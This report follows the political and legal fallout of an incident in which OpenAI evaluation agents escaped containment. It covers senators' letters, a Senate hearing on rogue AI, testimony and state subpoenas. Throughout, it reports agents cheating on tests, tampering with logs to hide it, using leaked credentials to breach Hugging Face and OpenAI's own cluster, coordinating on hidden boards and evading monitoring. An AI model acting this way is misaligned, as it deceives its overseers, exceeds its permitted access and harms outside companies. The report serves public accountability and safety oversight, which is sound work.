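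OpenAI said that the wiki activity was separate from the July breach and that its wider review had found nothing as severe or as large. Both statements may well be true. Spam on a chemistry wiki is much less serious than administrator access to another company's servers. But if the wiki activity was separate, it was another incident that OpenAI had not disclosed.

Blumenthal wrote that the researchers' findings suggested OpenAI had learned of the wiki by June and taken steps to cut off access. He asked when the company found out that agents were using other sites and why it had not said so. The June date so far rests on the researchers' inference, but if it is right, people at OpenAI had seen agents coordinating in at least two places before the evaluations restarted on July 7. That would make it much harder to believe the claim that nobody understood what the message board meant, and it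 would make Hawley's charge stronger than the dates in his letter do.

Blumenthal asked OpenAI to list every website and channel the agents had used and to explain how it had missed thousands of public posts. He also asked for a list of every case in which its agents had escaped containment and done something unauthorised, citing an OpenAI employee quoted in Time magazine as saying that "related incidents have been happening for a while" inside the company. Casar had asked for a similar count in August and had not received it.

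Blumenthal was more precise than Hawley about the outside review. Citing The New York Times, he wrote that OpenAI had dictated the terms and allowed data on only one week. The agreed period was longer, but the reviewers could check only about a week for themselves. He asked whether OpenAI had refused them anything they requested, whether they had received data on the German site, and whether they had unrestricted access to the prompt and orchestration logs, which record what OpenAI told its agents to do and how it ran them. METR had already published much of the answer about access. OpenAI had not explained why it chose such a narrow period.

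Two more questions were about Astra, which OpenAI had released on September 3. The company had acknowledged that Astra was "less monitorable" than earlier models, and Blumenthal asked why it had released such a model only weeks after the breach. He also asked how OpenAI had assessed design changes that let a model do more of its reasoning without writing it out. These changes matter for any future investigation because METR and Redwood had worked out the agents' motives largely by reading their written reasoning.

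Blumenthal's last question was about OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which advises the board of directors on critical safety decisions. He asked when the committee had learned of the breaches, what part it had played in the investigation, and whether the company had rejected or failed to carry out any of the committee's recommendations.

No news outlet appears to have reported a reply from OpenAI to Blumenthal. The company may have replied privately, and as a member of the Senate minority he could not force it to reply. His office publicised the letter the day he sent it, so it might well have publicised a poor reply too, but its silence is weak evidence either way.

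## From the letter to the Senate hearing of September 30

OpenAI had a lot of contact with Congress in the three weeks after Hawley's letter, but the company says they discussed future legislation. On September 30, the day before his deadline, Hawley held a hearing on rogue AI agents. He said Altman had declined his invitation. Five outside experts testified instead, including the president of METR, whose staff had worked on the outside review of the breach.

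### OpenAI's campaign for federal rules

On September 9, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, wrote in a blog post that the prospect of AI speeding up AI development "demands more than voluntary commitments". He called for "mandatory, capability-based national regulation", meaning rules that depend on what a model can do. Shah (2026) noted in *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* that Congress had not yet passed a federal framework for AI, while several states had passed their own laws.

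*OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists the company's main requests as testing protocols, independent assessment, incident reporting, and evaluations that a model must pass before release. OpenAI also proposed requiring written notice whenever a model bypasses security controls.

The value of such a notice would depend on what triggers it. A rule covering every circumvention would have required a notice in late May, when an OpenAI team saw that an agent had internet access it should not have had. If the rule let staff decide which cases were serious enough to report, Congress might still have heard nothing until July.

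OpenAI also had commercial reasons to want a federal law. One national standard is easier to comply with than a different one in each state, and the company was preparing to sell shares to the public. The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* reports that OpenAI says it already meets the requirements it proposed, and that a super PAC (a political group that can spend unlimited sums) funded by its president was spending against state regulation. None of this makes the proposals bad, but it does mean they would require less sacrifice from OpenAI.

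OpenAI had already reported its agents' takeover of a German wiki under the European Union's incident reporting requirement. American senators had no similar law to rely on, so they had to ask the company for information.

By mid-September, OpenAI was the strongest supporter of bipartisan talks on AI rules in the Senate Commerce Committee. Gold and Wu (2026) reported in *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* that Anthropic, Democrats and AI safety groups worried the talks would let the industry police itself. A top OpenAI executive also endorsed a plan to require outside safety reviews of AI companies' technology, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*.

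The METR and Redwood review is a good way to judge how much that endorsement means. OpenAI chose the dates the review covered and could cut non-public material from the published text. If a law let the company keep those powers, the audits could have the same gaps. Letting the auditor decide what to examine would be a much bigger concession than the endorsement.

### The Sanders briefing

Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, planned a private briefing on September 16 for senators of both parties. The speakers were to be Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks; Max Tegmark, who co-founded the Future of Life Institute and has long argued for more caution; and Ajeya Cotra, one of the three people who carried out the METR and Redwood review. The Next Web noted that nobody from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta was due to speak. In 2023, senators had invited technology executives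 to similar forums and asked them which rules they could accept.

Cotra was the most important speaker for the investigation because she had worked with more of the agents' records than almost anyone outside OpenAI. It isn't clear how much more she could have told senators in private. OpenAI had the right to remove material from the published review, and nothing public indicates whether she was free to tell them what it had removed.

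The German wiki was another likely subject. The Next Web reported that no monitoring system had caught the activity there, and that two outside researchers found it by searching the internet. This is a little hard to reconcile with Blumenthal's suggestion that OpenAI knew about the wiki by June. Both could be right if an employee found it another way, but then the company's decision to say nothing would be harder to excuse than its monitoring systems' failure to catch the activity.

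Three speakers sharing an hour would have had little time for the details of one breach anyway. Sanders wanted to discuss the "extraordinary dangers that AI poses for humanity", and Axios reported that a pause in AI development was on the agenda. Sanders had already written to three AI chief executives urging them to stop building, and introduced a bill to give the public a 50% stake in OpenAI.

### Altman's absence

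Hawley's subcommittee held a hearing titled "Rogue AI: Securing the Homeland Against AI Agent Attacks" at 2:30 p.m. on Wednesday, September 30, according to the Senate Committee on Homeland Security & Governmental Affairs' *Rogue AI* (2026). Hawley said at the hearing that Altman had turned down his invitation.

OpenAI did not dispute this. A spokesperson said the company had received the invitation on Friday, September 25, and had held "dozens of meetings in recent weeks" with members of both parties in both chambers, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026).

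The two accounts are compatible, but both are incomplete. If OpenAI has the date right, Hawley waited 16 days after opening his investigation to invite Altman, and then gave him two full working days' notice. A chief executive could easily have had a real scheduling conflict. Hawley has not publicly explained the timing or said whether he would have accepted another executive or another date. A late invitation carries little risk for a senator, who can use a refusal to make a point, as Hawley did when Mark Zuckerberg did not attend his hearing on chatbots.

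OpenAI mentioned the short notice but did not say it was the reason Altman declined. In its published statement, the company did not explain his decision or say whether it had offered a substitute, a later date or written testimony. The heads of leading AI companies had been at the White House the day before, so if Altman was among them, distance does not explain why he declined.

The "dozens of meetings" are a weak substitute for attending the hearing. OpenAI said they were about "federal policies to advance AI safety", so they may not have covered the breach at all. The spokesperson also looked forward to "continuing to work constructively and proactively with Senator Hawley", which implies some earlier contact with him, but that too was about legislation. A company can steer the conversation in a private meeting. The witnesses on September 30 answered senators under oath and in public,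 and if Altman had attended, a senator could have asked him who approved the restart in July.

The spokesperson's published remarks did not mention the 16 questions, although the answers were due the next day. No remark by Hawley at the hearing about OpenAI's cooperation with his letter has surfaced either. If OpenAI had already told him it would not answer, he would have had every reason to say so there. The lack of any known remark is slight evidence that the company had not refused outright by then, but it is little help in judging whether answers were on the way.

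### What the witnesses added about the breach

Chris Painter, METR's president, provided the most factual information. He repeated METR's figures for the message board and the attack, with one discrepancy. Liu reported him as saying that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents, but METR's review, which is the better source, gives at least tens of thousands. Painter may have been counting something narrower, or someone may have made a mistake.

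More importantly, Painter testified that the agents worked out how to cheat on the tests and then spent days trying to hide it by interfering with logs and disguising how they had completed their tasks. He said that breaking into Hugging Face was "just an offshoot of this much more ambitious goal".

This fits METR's earlier finding about motive, and it makes OpenAI's description of agents hunting for solutions look even less complete.

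Painter's evidence is only a partial defense against Hawley's charge of recklessness. If the agents were hiding their activity, OpenAI's staff have a somewhat better excuse for missing signs in July, but not for June 27, when responders had already found the message board and advised letting the run continue. The agents also tried to tamper with logs, so some of the records OpenAI could hand over might contain entries they had altered.

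Daniel Kokotajlo raised the incidents that METR had not been allowed to examine. He forecast the future of AI at OpenAI until 2024, when he resigned partly because he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly. He now runs the AI Futures Project, a small research nonprofit. He told the senators that there had been "multiple rogue swarms", at least one of which had seriously compromised OpenAI's own infrastructure. METR had been able to investigate only one of these incidents, over six days on the premises. He compared this to being invited to Jurassic Park to look into a worker's death but barred from asking about the other escaped dinosaurs. *Senate Testimony Sept 2026* (Kokotajlo, 2026) contains his full statement.

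The compromise Kokotajlo meant was probably one that OpenAI had already disclosed in August, when it said that agents had gained administrator access to one of its research clusters on July 19. He had left the company two years before the breach, and he cites no inside source in his statement for the other swarms. His complaint about the outside review is fair, though, because the review's terms left out the events of May and the attack on OpenAI's own systems.

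Kokotajlo also said that the models involved had "apparently" undergone some alignment training and had reasonable-looking scores on alignment evaluations. If so, OpenAI's promise of better alignment training is less reassuring, because those scores had not predicted how the models would behave. But he hedged with "apparently" and did not name the evaluations.

None of the five witnesses worked at OpenAI, so none could say from direct knowledge who let the June run continue or who approved the restart. Painter's organisation had agreed not to examine those decisions. The hearing gave the subcommittee a clearer account of what the agents did but left Hawley's main questions about the people in charge for OpenAI to answer in its reply.

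### Warnings about later systems

Much of the rest of the testimony was about AI's future. Marius Hobbhahn runs Apollo Research, which studies scheming, its term for when models knowingly deceive people while pursuing their own goals. He called the recent incidents "warning shots" and said leading AI companies could develop fully automated AI researchers within two years.

In *On Testifying on Misaligned AI in the U.S. Senate*, Hobbhahn (2026) gave some of the evidence behind his concern. When asked to speed up the code for training a small model, Anthropic's Claude made it three times faster in May 2025 and 52 times faster in April 2026. Claude was also leading 26% of Anthropic's internal AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. These figures support his claim that abilities are growing quickly, but they don't show that the models are deceptive.

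Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, asked Hobbhahn how far off AI systems were from communicating in a form that people could no longer clearly interpret. "Minus 12 months," he replied. Researchers studying an OpenAI model the year before had seen reasoning that was partly not in English and that people could not fully understand. Hobbhahn said other models could perhaps learn to translate it, but that would be a "very brittle solution".

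Even if OpenAI gave Hawley every transcript after a breach by a model like that, his staff might not learn why OpenAI's agents attacked another company.

Hobbhahn wanted Congress to consider requiring "embedded evaluations", according to LaCasse in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*. Qualified independent researchers would get the same access as employees and test models throughout development, which would go well beyond six days of visits after the breach. He also recommended monitoring models during training, testing and deployment, and keeping their reasoning readable.

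Kokotajlo was more pessimistic. He saw about a 50% chance that AI companies will have automated the whole research process by the end of 2028, and expected them then to run swarms hundreds of times larger than the one that attacked Hugging Face. He said people would supervise such a system as a board of directors supervises a company, relying on explanations written by the AIs. He expected oversight to get harder because models increasingly detect when someone is testing them, their reasoning is becoming less readable, and they are becoming good enough at hacking to cover up evidence.

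Kokotajlo proposed that AI companies disclose far more, including incident logs, which is close to what Casar had asked OpenAI for in August. He also proposed that they use much less of their computing power for AI research. He cited estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic each used around half of theirs for it, and suggested 10% as an example of a lower share. He said Altman had agreed in principle on the need to "pace the frontier" but had not meaningfully done so.

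Kurt Gaudette, a senior vice president at the industrial security firm Dragos, told the senators that AI is "compressing time and lowering the barrier to entry" for attacks on industrial systems, though it is not necessarily inventing new methods. According to Liu, he gave the example of a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico. An AI system steered a hacker towards the network that controls the utility's equipment, then tried thousands of passwords. The attempt failed because the utility no longer used its default logins.

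The Monterrey attack differs from the Hugging Face breach in that a person was behind it, while nobody had told OpenAI's agents to attack anyone. But the defence is partly the same, because exposed credentials gave OpenAI's agents an opening too. Many small American utilities lack the staff and money to watch their own networks. Gaudette wanted better information sharing and a clearer federal contact for operators under attack.

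### Liability, standards and China

Hawley used the hearing mainly to argue that developers should pay for the damage their agents do. He said that AI agents are a product, and that if a company recklessly makes one that crashes a hospital emergency room or shuts down a bank, the people who made it should be responsible. The day before, he had announced plans for a bill along these lines. He was less sure that AI would lead to human extinction, although he had cited researchers' warnings about it in his letter.

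He also harshly criticized the industry's requests to Congress. He said AI executives admit that their product is out of control, then immediately add "we're not responsible for it" and ask for an exemption from antitrust law. He added that they say they would love regulation, "except that they want to write all the regulations". He did not name OpenAI, but the remark applied to its September campaign. Press summaries of the company's proposals mention testing, audits and reporting, but not liability.

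Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, said that state negligence and product liability law might already cover harm by AI agents, as might the ban on unfair and deceptive trade practices that the Federal Trade Commission enforces. Criminal hacking laws fit less well, he said, because prosecutors often have to prove intent, a standard that legislators wrote with human defendants in mind. He told Liu that without new legislation there would be "a lot of confusing case law".

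Ohm suggested letting people sue AI developers and deployers under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking law, when an agent carries out a cyberattack. For the worst harms, he favoured strict liability, under which a company pays for the damage whether or not it was careless.

Hawley's document requests matter more if victims have to prove that a company was reckless, because they would then need evidence of what its staff knew, such as OpenAI's internal messages from June and July. Under strict liability those messages would hardly matter, because a victim would only have to show that the agents caused the harm. But Ohm proposed strict liability for physical injury, death and damage to critical infrastructure. The Hugging Face breach is not known to have caused any of these, so a victim of a similar breach would probably still have to prove fault or rely on Ohm's proposed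 right to sue.

Other Republicans on the subcommittee were mostly closer to the position of President Trump, who has urged restraint on regulation so that American companies can compete with China. Rick Scott of Florida said that "we've got to continue to be competitive with AI". Joni Ernst of Iowa wanted stronger safeguards but opposed a halt, saying, "If we pause, we're not going to see China pause." Ashley Moody of Florida was more interested in AI-powered fraud and harm to children, and asked the witnesses about transparency, information sharing and incident reporting.

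Ernst's argument is a better reply to Kokotajlo than to Hawley. Liability would not stop a company from developing anything, though the threat of large damages might slow it. A cap on computing power for research would slow the company directly, but Kokotajlo argued that slower progress in America would slow China's most advanced AI too.

The Democrats also disagreed among themselves about China. Gary Peters of Michigan said that policymakers were "between a rock and a hard place", because slowing down could put the United States at a disadvantage if China set no similar limits. Gallego doubted that a government that restricts the internet so tightly was "just going to allow AI rogue agents to go crazy". That is a reasonable answer to the claim that Beijing would tolerate agents outside its control. It doesn't settle whether China would develop AI more slowly, since a government can control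 its companies tightly and still push them to move fast.

The Democrats were more united on mandatory rules. Andy Kim of New Jersey, the ranking member, worried that companies may never report many incidents, leaving the government unaware of how common they are. He also said that Congress could not rely on voluntary commitments that might prove to be "empty declarations". AI executives had signed such commitments at the White House the day before, and Trump called them "morally binding". Blumenthal urged support for the bill he and Hawley had introduced in 2025 to have the Department of Energy test advanced AI. Roll Call reported that the incidents covered by the bill could include loss of control, use of a system as a weapon by foreign adversaries, and serious erosion of civil liberties or the labour market.

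Hawley therefore had more support for binding rules on AI companies from Democrats than from his own party. In their reported remarks, his Republican colleagues talked about China, fraud and children, and said little about what OpenAI had done in June and July or whether it would answer his letter.

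## The October 1 deadline and what OpenAI is known to have produced

As of early December 2026, there are no known reports that OpenAI has replied to Hawley or produced any documents, either by the October 1 deadline or since. There is also no sign that it has given the subcommittee the details missing from the August report, or published them.

OpenAI may still have responded to the letter. Companies often answer Congress in private, and the public may learn of a reply only if someone releases it, as Casar did with the one he received. A company can also send documents in batches over several months when a request is as large as Hawley's. If Hawley offered a confidentiality agreement, as he did in the 2025 chatbot letter his office published, the documents would probably have stayed out of the press. OpenAI's lawyers could also have asked for more time or offered staff a briefing without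 either side announcing it.

Much of the press coverage came too early to show whether OpenAI met the deadline. Roll Call published its account of the hearing at 5 a.m. on October 1, when OpenAI still had the whole working day to reply.

Hawley has publicised refusals before, so the lack of any known complaint from him since the deadline is slight evidence of some private contact rather than a flat refusal. It would also fit with OpenAI having sent a reply with little information and Hawley having turned his attention to his liability bill.

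### What OpenAI published after the letter

OpenAI's known statements after September 9 were either about policy or short comments to reporters. Its blog post calling for national rules, its response to the senators' letters and its remarks on Altman's absence added no new facts about the breach. No later technical account has surfaced, so the August report remains OpenAI's fullest account of what happened.

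Shortly before Hawley wrote, OpenAI had also said it was working on a framework for disclosing misalignment incidents, meaning cases where models act against their developers' intentions, and would share it soon. In its statement about the German wiki, reproduced in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, the company said it was "past time for us to define standards" for such disclosures. It is unclear whether OpenAI has shared the framework.

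The statement helps explain why the public heard nothing until August about what happened in May. OpenAI said it had historically treated misalignment as a research question, to be written up in publications such as the technical documents that accompany new models. It had handled the Hugging Face breach as a security incident because it affected outsiders.

On May 26, agents found six Hugging Face user credentials exposed on the internet and used them to create a repository on the platform, according to OpenAI's August report. One agent then built a small relay there for sending requests to other websites. OpenAI has no evidence that this led to the July breach, and the damage seems to have been slight. Still, agents were using other people's credentials on Hugging Face more than six weeks before they attacked it, and OpenAI doesn't say when its staff found out about the May activity.

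The wiki incident also gives little reason to expect OpenAI to restore missing details unprompted. The company confirmed the incident only after Reuters had reported it (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*).

### How much the public record already answers

Even without a reply, anyone can check the subjects of Hawley's questions against what OpenAI and others have published.

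*OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026), published the same day as the August report, lists what OpenAI left out, including the exact prompt it gave the agents. ExploitGym comes with standard prompts that a company can use as they are or adapt, and OpenAI did not respond to a question about this. The prompt would show whether the agents had been told to stay inside the test environment. If they ignored that instruction, the failure lies mostly in training, but if they never received it, some of the blame belongs to whoever set up the test.

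| Subject of Hawley's request | Publicly answered? | What is public and what is missing |
|---|---|---|
| What the agents did | Mostly | OpenAI published a detailed timeline, and METR reconstructed the week of July 7–13 from the agents' records. |
| Why they did it | Partly | OpenAI and METR agree that the agents wanted to cheat but describe the main motive differently. |
| Technical details | Partly | OpenAI describes the attack methods. The prompt is missing, as Forlini noted, and so are the name of the internal model and the identity of "Organization 1". |
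| Leaders' decisions in June and July | No | OpenAI reports what happened but not who decided it or why. |
| Internal communications | No | OpenAI quotes messages between agents but none between employees. |
| Policies in force before the breach | Barely | OpenAI mentions an existing AI Safety Incident Response Plan but doesn't reproduce it. |
| Changes since the breach | Mostly | OpenAI lists many changes. No outside review has confirmed that they work. |
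| Other incidents | Partly | OpenAI describes events in May, June and July, and Engadget carries its statement on the wiki. Casar asked for a count and did not get one. |
| Who pays when agents cause harm | No | Kapko reports Hawley's question. OpenAI's statement in the same article doesn't address it. |

OpenAI has said a lot about its agents but very little about its employees. Hawley could have learned most of what he wanted to know about the attack by reading the August report closely. To support the charge of recklessness, he needed information about decisions, communications and earlier policies, and those rows are nearly empty.

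The incident response plan is the easiest of these gaps to fill. OpenAI says it is adding a procedure for misaligned models to the plan, so the plan existed before the breach. This suggests the old version had no such procedure, but it may have had rules on suspicious activity inside the research network, which the monitoring tool flagged on June 27.

Two other sets of records would have been fairly easy to produce by October 1. METR had already given OpenAI a fuller, private version of its report, which the company could have forwarded. Staff had also preserved the storage of the compromised Artifactory server when they took it offline on July 5. The rebuild cleared the first message board from the live system, but much of the board may survive in the preserved storage. Those messages would help fill in the weeks before the restart, which METR and Redwood could barely examine.

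### Who approved the July restart

OpenAI has published enough to reconstruct the restart almost hour by hour, except for the decision itself.

After Artifactory failed, responders opened a security incident at 19:50 UTC on July 5. They found a user account, storage areas and add-ons that nobody had authorised. The add-ons could run commands on the server. Responders had a rebuilt server online by 01:16 UTC on July 6.

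OpenAI also revoked the agents' credentials and restricted the requests that agents could send to Artifactory. The responders may not have heard of the message board, but they must at least have suspected that agents were behind the compromise, because they were taking access away from them. OpenAI's defence is that its incident leaders did not understand how the agents were communicating, but a manager didn't need to understand that to ask why a test was taking over the company's servers.

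Judging by METR's transcripts, the evaluations were running again by about 21:00 UTC on July 7. According to OpenAI's timeline, agents had reached the public internet by 00:06 UTC on July 8, so the repairs kept them off it for about three hours.

Neither OpenAI's August report nor its shorter post identifies who allowed the tests to resume. OpenAI writes in the report that the "workloads resumed" and in the post that "we restarted cybersecurity evaluations", which confirms only that the company restarted them. Hawley blamed "leadership", and he may be right.

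There may not have been a clear decision to restart the tests. Researchers could have resumed them once the server was working, with each team assuming that another had checked whether this was safe. OpenAI says its new procedure will clarify who can approve restoring a system after an incident, which fits that possibility. But the same promise would make sense if a senior manager had approved the restart and OpenAI now thought that person lacked the right expertise.

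If a named executive approved the restart after reading the July 5 findings, Hawley would have good evidence for his charge. If nobody did, the charge against any one person would be weaker, but the company would look worse, because nobody was in charge of deciding whether to keep running tens of thousands of agents with reduced safeguards.

OpenAI imposed much stricter controls after July 20 than any it describes for July 7. It blocked ExploitGym completely, and it says each type of work now needs its own clearance to resume, with limits on network access and extra monitoring. Even lower-risk cybersecurity tests did not get automatic approval.

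The file for the July 5 incident, any approval from July 6 or 7, and messages between the security staff and the researchers running ExploitGym would settle the matter. JFrog may also have evidence. OpenAI reported the Artifactory flaw to JFrog on July 6, one day before the tests resumed, and what it told JFrog could show how seriously it took the compromise at that point. Hawley could ask JFrog for those communications.

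### Who heard about the May warning

The late-May warning is harder to trace. OpenAI doesn't name the internal team that noticed the message board and the forbidden internet access, and it doesn't say whether that team's job was research or security, or whether anyone wrote a report.

It isn't clear what the team saw. At 18:24 UTC on May 26, agents first used Artifactory as a relay to reach outside websites. Less than three hours later, another group of agents had its own relay running on Hugging Face's platform. This group had used a different OpenAI service, one meant to give some agents controlled access to the internet, so the team may not have counted its activity as forbidden. If the team did see the second group's activity, the first warning already involved Hugging Face.

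OpenAI has narrowed down the possible recipients a little by saying that the leaders who handled the July 5 incident did not know about the board. If that is accurate, the late-May team either did not tell those leaders about the board or did not make itself understood, and the responders who found the board on June 27 did not get the message through either. Those responders had only eight days before the incident and were working on much the same problem.

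But OpenAI's statement covers only those leaders. It would still be true if the late-May team had told the head of its own research group, the people running the training, or a senior executive. Readers could take it to mean that nobody important knew, which OpenAI has not said. A direct answer to The Next Web's question about where the observation went would be more useful than another general statement about lessons learned.

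OpenAI has been more open about who knew after the alarm on July 19 than about who knew before it. In its first post, on July 21, the company said it was conducting its review "with oversight from the Safety and Security Committee", and the August report adds that response teams reported regularly to executives. OpenAI has not said publicly when the committee first learned of the breaches, a question Blumenthal (2026) had asked.

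A complete answer would include who made the observation in late May, whom they told, and what that person did next. OpenAI should be able to find this out by interviewing one team and reading its messages. It had examined millions of agent runs for signs of misbehaviour by August 26, so it easily had the resources to do this. It may well know the answer already. In August, OpenAI was still reviewing how staff had handled the early signals, which was a fair reason to wait a few weeks before blaming anyone but is a weaker one in December.

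### Reasons to withhold, and how good they are

The only reason OpenAI is known to have given publicly for removing details is intellectual property, which it cited for cuts to METR's report. Some of those cuts were very small. For example, one of the leading agents had named itself PHASEONE followed by a number, and METR had to print the name as "PHASEONE[big]" because OpenAI considered the number sensitive.

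A competitor might learn something from a number like that about how OpenAI trains or tests its models, but it's hard to see how sharing it with Senate staff bound by a confidentiality agreement would harm the company. OpenAI might reasonably withhold the details of its training methods, since someone could leak them despite the agreement, but the name of the person who approved a restart isn't intellectual property.

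Security is a more serious concern. On July 19, agents read 956 stored secrets from one of OpenAI's own systems, including Artifactory keys and credentials for the company's security monitoring software. Logs from that day could help an attacker if any of those secrets still work or if the logs show how the company's network is laid out, so OpenAI would be right not to publish them in full.

The security argument for withholding details is now much weaker for the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI has already described the main techniques, and it worked with JFrog to test the fixes for Artifactory. Hugging Face's own account of July 29 went further, and Forlini noted that it contained specific lines of code, while OpenAI's had none. OpenAI, whose agents did the hacking, needs a good explanation for publishing less than the victim did. It could also remove working passwords and keys from a log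 and hand over the rest.

The breach also involved other companies' information, including private code, customer data and user accounts. OpenAI has no right to publish it on its own authority, and "Organization 1" may have asked not to be named. Organization 1 had done little wrong, since agents got into one of its users' accounts with a credential that had already leaked elsewhere.

Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, however, urged OpenAI in July to show "radical transparency" and asked it to release the details of the hack for others in the industry to study, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. OpenAI therefore can't easily cite Hugging Face's confidentiality as a reason to be vague about the attack, though Delangue could speak only for his own company and surely did not want his customers' data published. OpenAI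 could ask the other companies for permission, or identify them to the subcommittee in private. It has already named Modal, a cloud company whose customer's application the agents took over, and published Modal's statement that its platform was not compromised.

Litigation probably worries OpenAI's lawyers most. The Next Web reported that 15 states had already told the company to preserve evidence when Hawley wrote. An employee's message that looks careless in a Senate document could look worse in court, and sharing it with Hawley would make it hard to keep from other investigators. The company ran its response with outside lawyers, and says CrowdStrike was among the experts retained to assist them. Companies often arrange investigations this way so they can claim that the findings are covered by legal privilege, which keeps communications with their lawyers confidential.

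Privilege can protect what OpenAI told its lawyers after the breach, and perhaps some of CrowdStrike's analysis, but not the underlying facts. Messages that staff exchanged on June 27 or July 7, before anyone at OpenAI knew its agents had broken into Hugging Face, probably weren't requests for legal advice. Fear of being sued is a poor reason to withhold such messages from a senator or the public, though it explains why a company would want to.

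OpenAI also has a good reason to leave employees' names out of a public report. The staff on call on June 27 may have been fairly junior, and naming them could expose them to harassment over a judgment call they made with partial information. But OpenAI could give the job title and seniority of whoever approved the restart, which would be enough to test Hawley's claim that leadership approved it.

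## Demands from state attorneys general and a lawsuit over the same breach

State investigators have obtained at least one fact from OpenAI that two members of Congress, Casar and Blumenthal, requested and did not get: the number of times its agents had escaped its control. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the company over the breach in November. He alleges in his complaint that OpenAI acknowledged more than 80 such incidents to investigators but had disclosed only 27 to the public, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

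Unlike Hawley, Alabama and California have both used subpoenas, and OpenAI faces two lawsuits over the breach, one from California and one from a nonprofit. Any of these subpoenas or lawsuits could force OpenAI to hand over the internal messages and names Hawley asked for, though investigators and lawyers would usually see them long before the public did.

### The letter from 15 states

The Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026) led the earliest of these efforts, a letter to Altman from 15 state attorneys general, dated August 3 and published the next day. The signatories included the attorney general of Missouri, Hawley's state. They asked OpenAI to preserve 11 categories of material, including records of how it discovered the breach, earlier intrusions by its agents, and complaints about safeguards in testing. They warned that OpenAI could face "spoliation sanctions", penalties a court can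 impose for destroying evidence, if it failed to preserve the material.

The states asked OpenAI to keep records, not to hand them over, so their demand is weaker than the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office's title, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, suggests. But the messages Hawley requested a month later should still exist as a result. One category of records covers notes that agents left for future versions of themselves and everything OpenAI did in response. The states took this category from a July 24 Reuters report, so OpenAI had notice to keep its records of the May warning before it told the public about the warning.

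The attorneys general also wanted OpenAI to ensure that no employee faced "any adverse action" for protected whistleblowing. OpenAI later fired three researchers. Whether it met the demand in their case depends largely on whether the law already protected what they did, since the letter gave them no new protection.

Finally, the states asked OpenAI to stop all internal evaluations that push models towards advanced hacking until it could show that it ran them responsibly. OpenAI had already blocked ExploitGym, but the request covered any test of that type. OpenAI is not known to have replied publicly.

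A larger coalition of 42 states subpoenaed OpenAI on June 12, a month before the breach. *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing* (Harvey, 2026) reports that the states wanted records on advertising, user data, the treatment of minors and older people, and ChatGPT's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. There is no sign that the coalition has extended its inquiry to cover the breach.

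### Alabama's subpoena

Alabama's attorney general, Steve Marshall, who had signed the 15-state letter, issued a subpoena to OpenAI on August 20 and announced it on August 24. The company had until 10 a.m. on September 14 to respond. The Alabama Attorney General's Office (2026) said it wanted to find out whether OpenAI had violated the state's Deceptive Trade Practices Act and other consumer protection laws.

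Consumer protection law does not easily apply to an attack on another company. Marshall would probably have to argue that OpenAI misled its customers, for example about how safely it tests its models. None of his 16 requests mentions Alabama's consumers, and The Next Web's *Alabama wants the name of everyone at OpenAI who raised a safety* called this the obvious objection. The subpoena states no penalty for refusing, so if OpenAI refused, Marshall would probably have to ask a court to enforce it.

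The requests, published in full in Alabama Attorney General's Office's *Deceptive Trade Practices Act Investigation, Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007*, cover most of what is missing from the August report:

- **The people involved.** OpenAI must identify every employee, officer and agent involved in the breach or in the testing that led to it. That should include whoever advised letting the June run continue and whoever approved the July restart.
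- **The May warning.** Marshall copied the states' wording about notes between agents, including the steps OpenAI took in response.
- **The unnamed platform.** OpenAI must identify every network, website, service and account involved, so it could not call one of them "Organization 1".
- **Earlier policies.** He wants all material on rules and oversight for safe testing, and on any concerns that these were lacking.
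- **Other incidents.** He asks for all documents on other unauthorised intrusions by OpenAI's agents, with no limit on dates.

Marshall defines the breach to include any unauthorised access by OpenAI's agents in July. That seems to cover the compromise of OpenAI's own research cluster on July 19, which METR and Redwood had agreed not to examine.

Hawley's most contentious request is for the name of everyone at OpenAI who has ever raised a concern about the safety or security of any model testing. The Next Web thought this complemented the states' demand to protect whistleblowers. It could also undermine that protection, since an employee who complained in confidence may not want the company to compile a list. The request would cover the two employees who reportedly warned executives about poor monitoring.

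Alabama requires someone to swear in an affidavit that the search was complete and that nothing was withheld except legally privileged material, so OpenAI could not easily respond as it had to Casar, by pointing to what it had already published. For each privileged document, OpenAI must list the date, author, recipients and a short description. Even if its lawyers withheld a message from July 6 or 7, the list could show who had been discussing the restart.

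After Marshall's announcement, OpenAI told TechCrunch that it would share a technical report with "relevant government authorities" and publish its findings. The August report came out two days after the announcement. It isn't clear whether OpenAI met the September deadline, objected, or negotiated a narrower request, as companies often do with subpoenas this broad. Alabama is not known to have released any documents it received.

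### California's subpoena

Bonta opened his investigation in early September. Unlike Marshall, he was one of the officials who had cleared OpenAI's restructuring in 2025. As part of that, he signed a binding agreement that required security commitments, including an internal committee to review the safety and security of each model, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which summarised a Politico story. He could therefore examine whether OpenAI had broken its promises to the state as well as the law.

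California Attorney General Bonta served his subpoena on September 30, the day of Hawley's hearing, and announced it the next day, which was Hawley's deadline. His office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) describes an investigation of "incidents" resulting from the operations of OpenAI and its models, so it extends beyond Hugging Face. According to Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*, the subpoena was meant to compel more details about the models' security and the risks they pose. Duball also mentioned reports that the Federal Trade Commission was likely to step up a probe of OpenAI and other developers.

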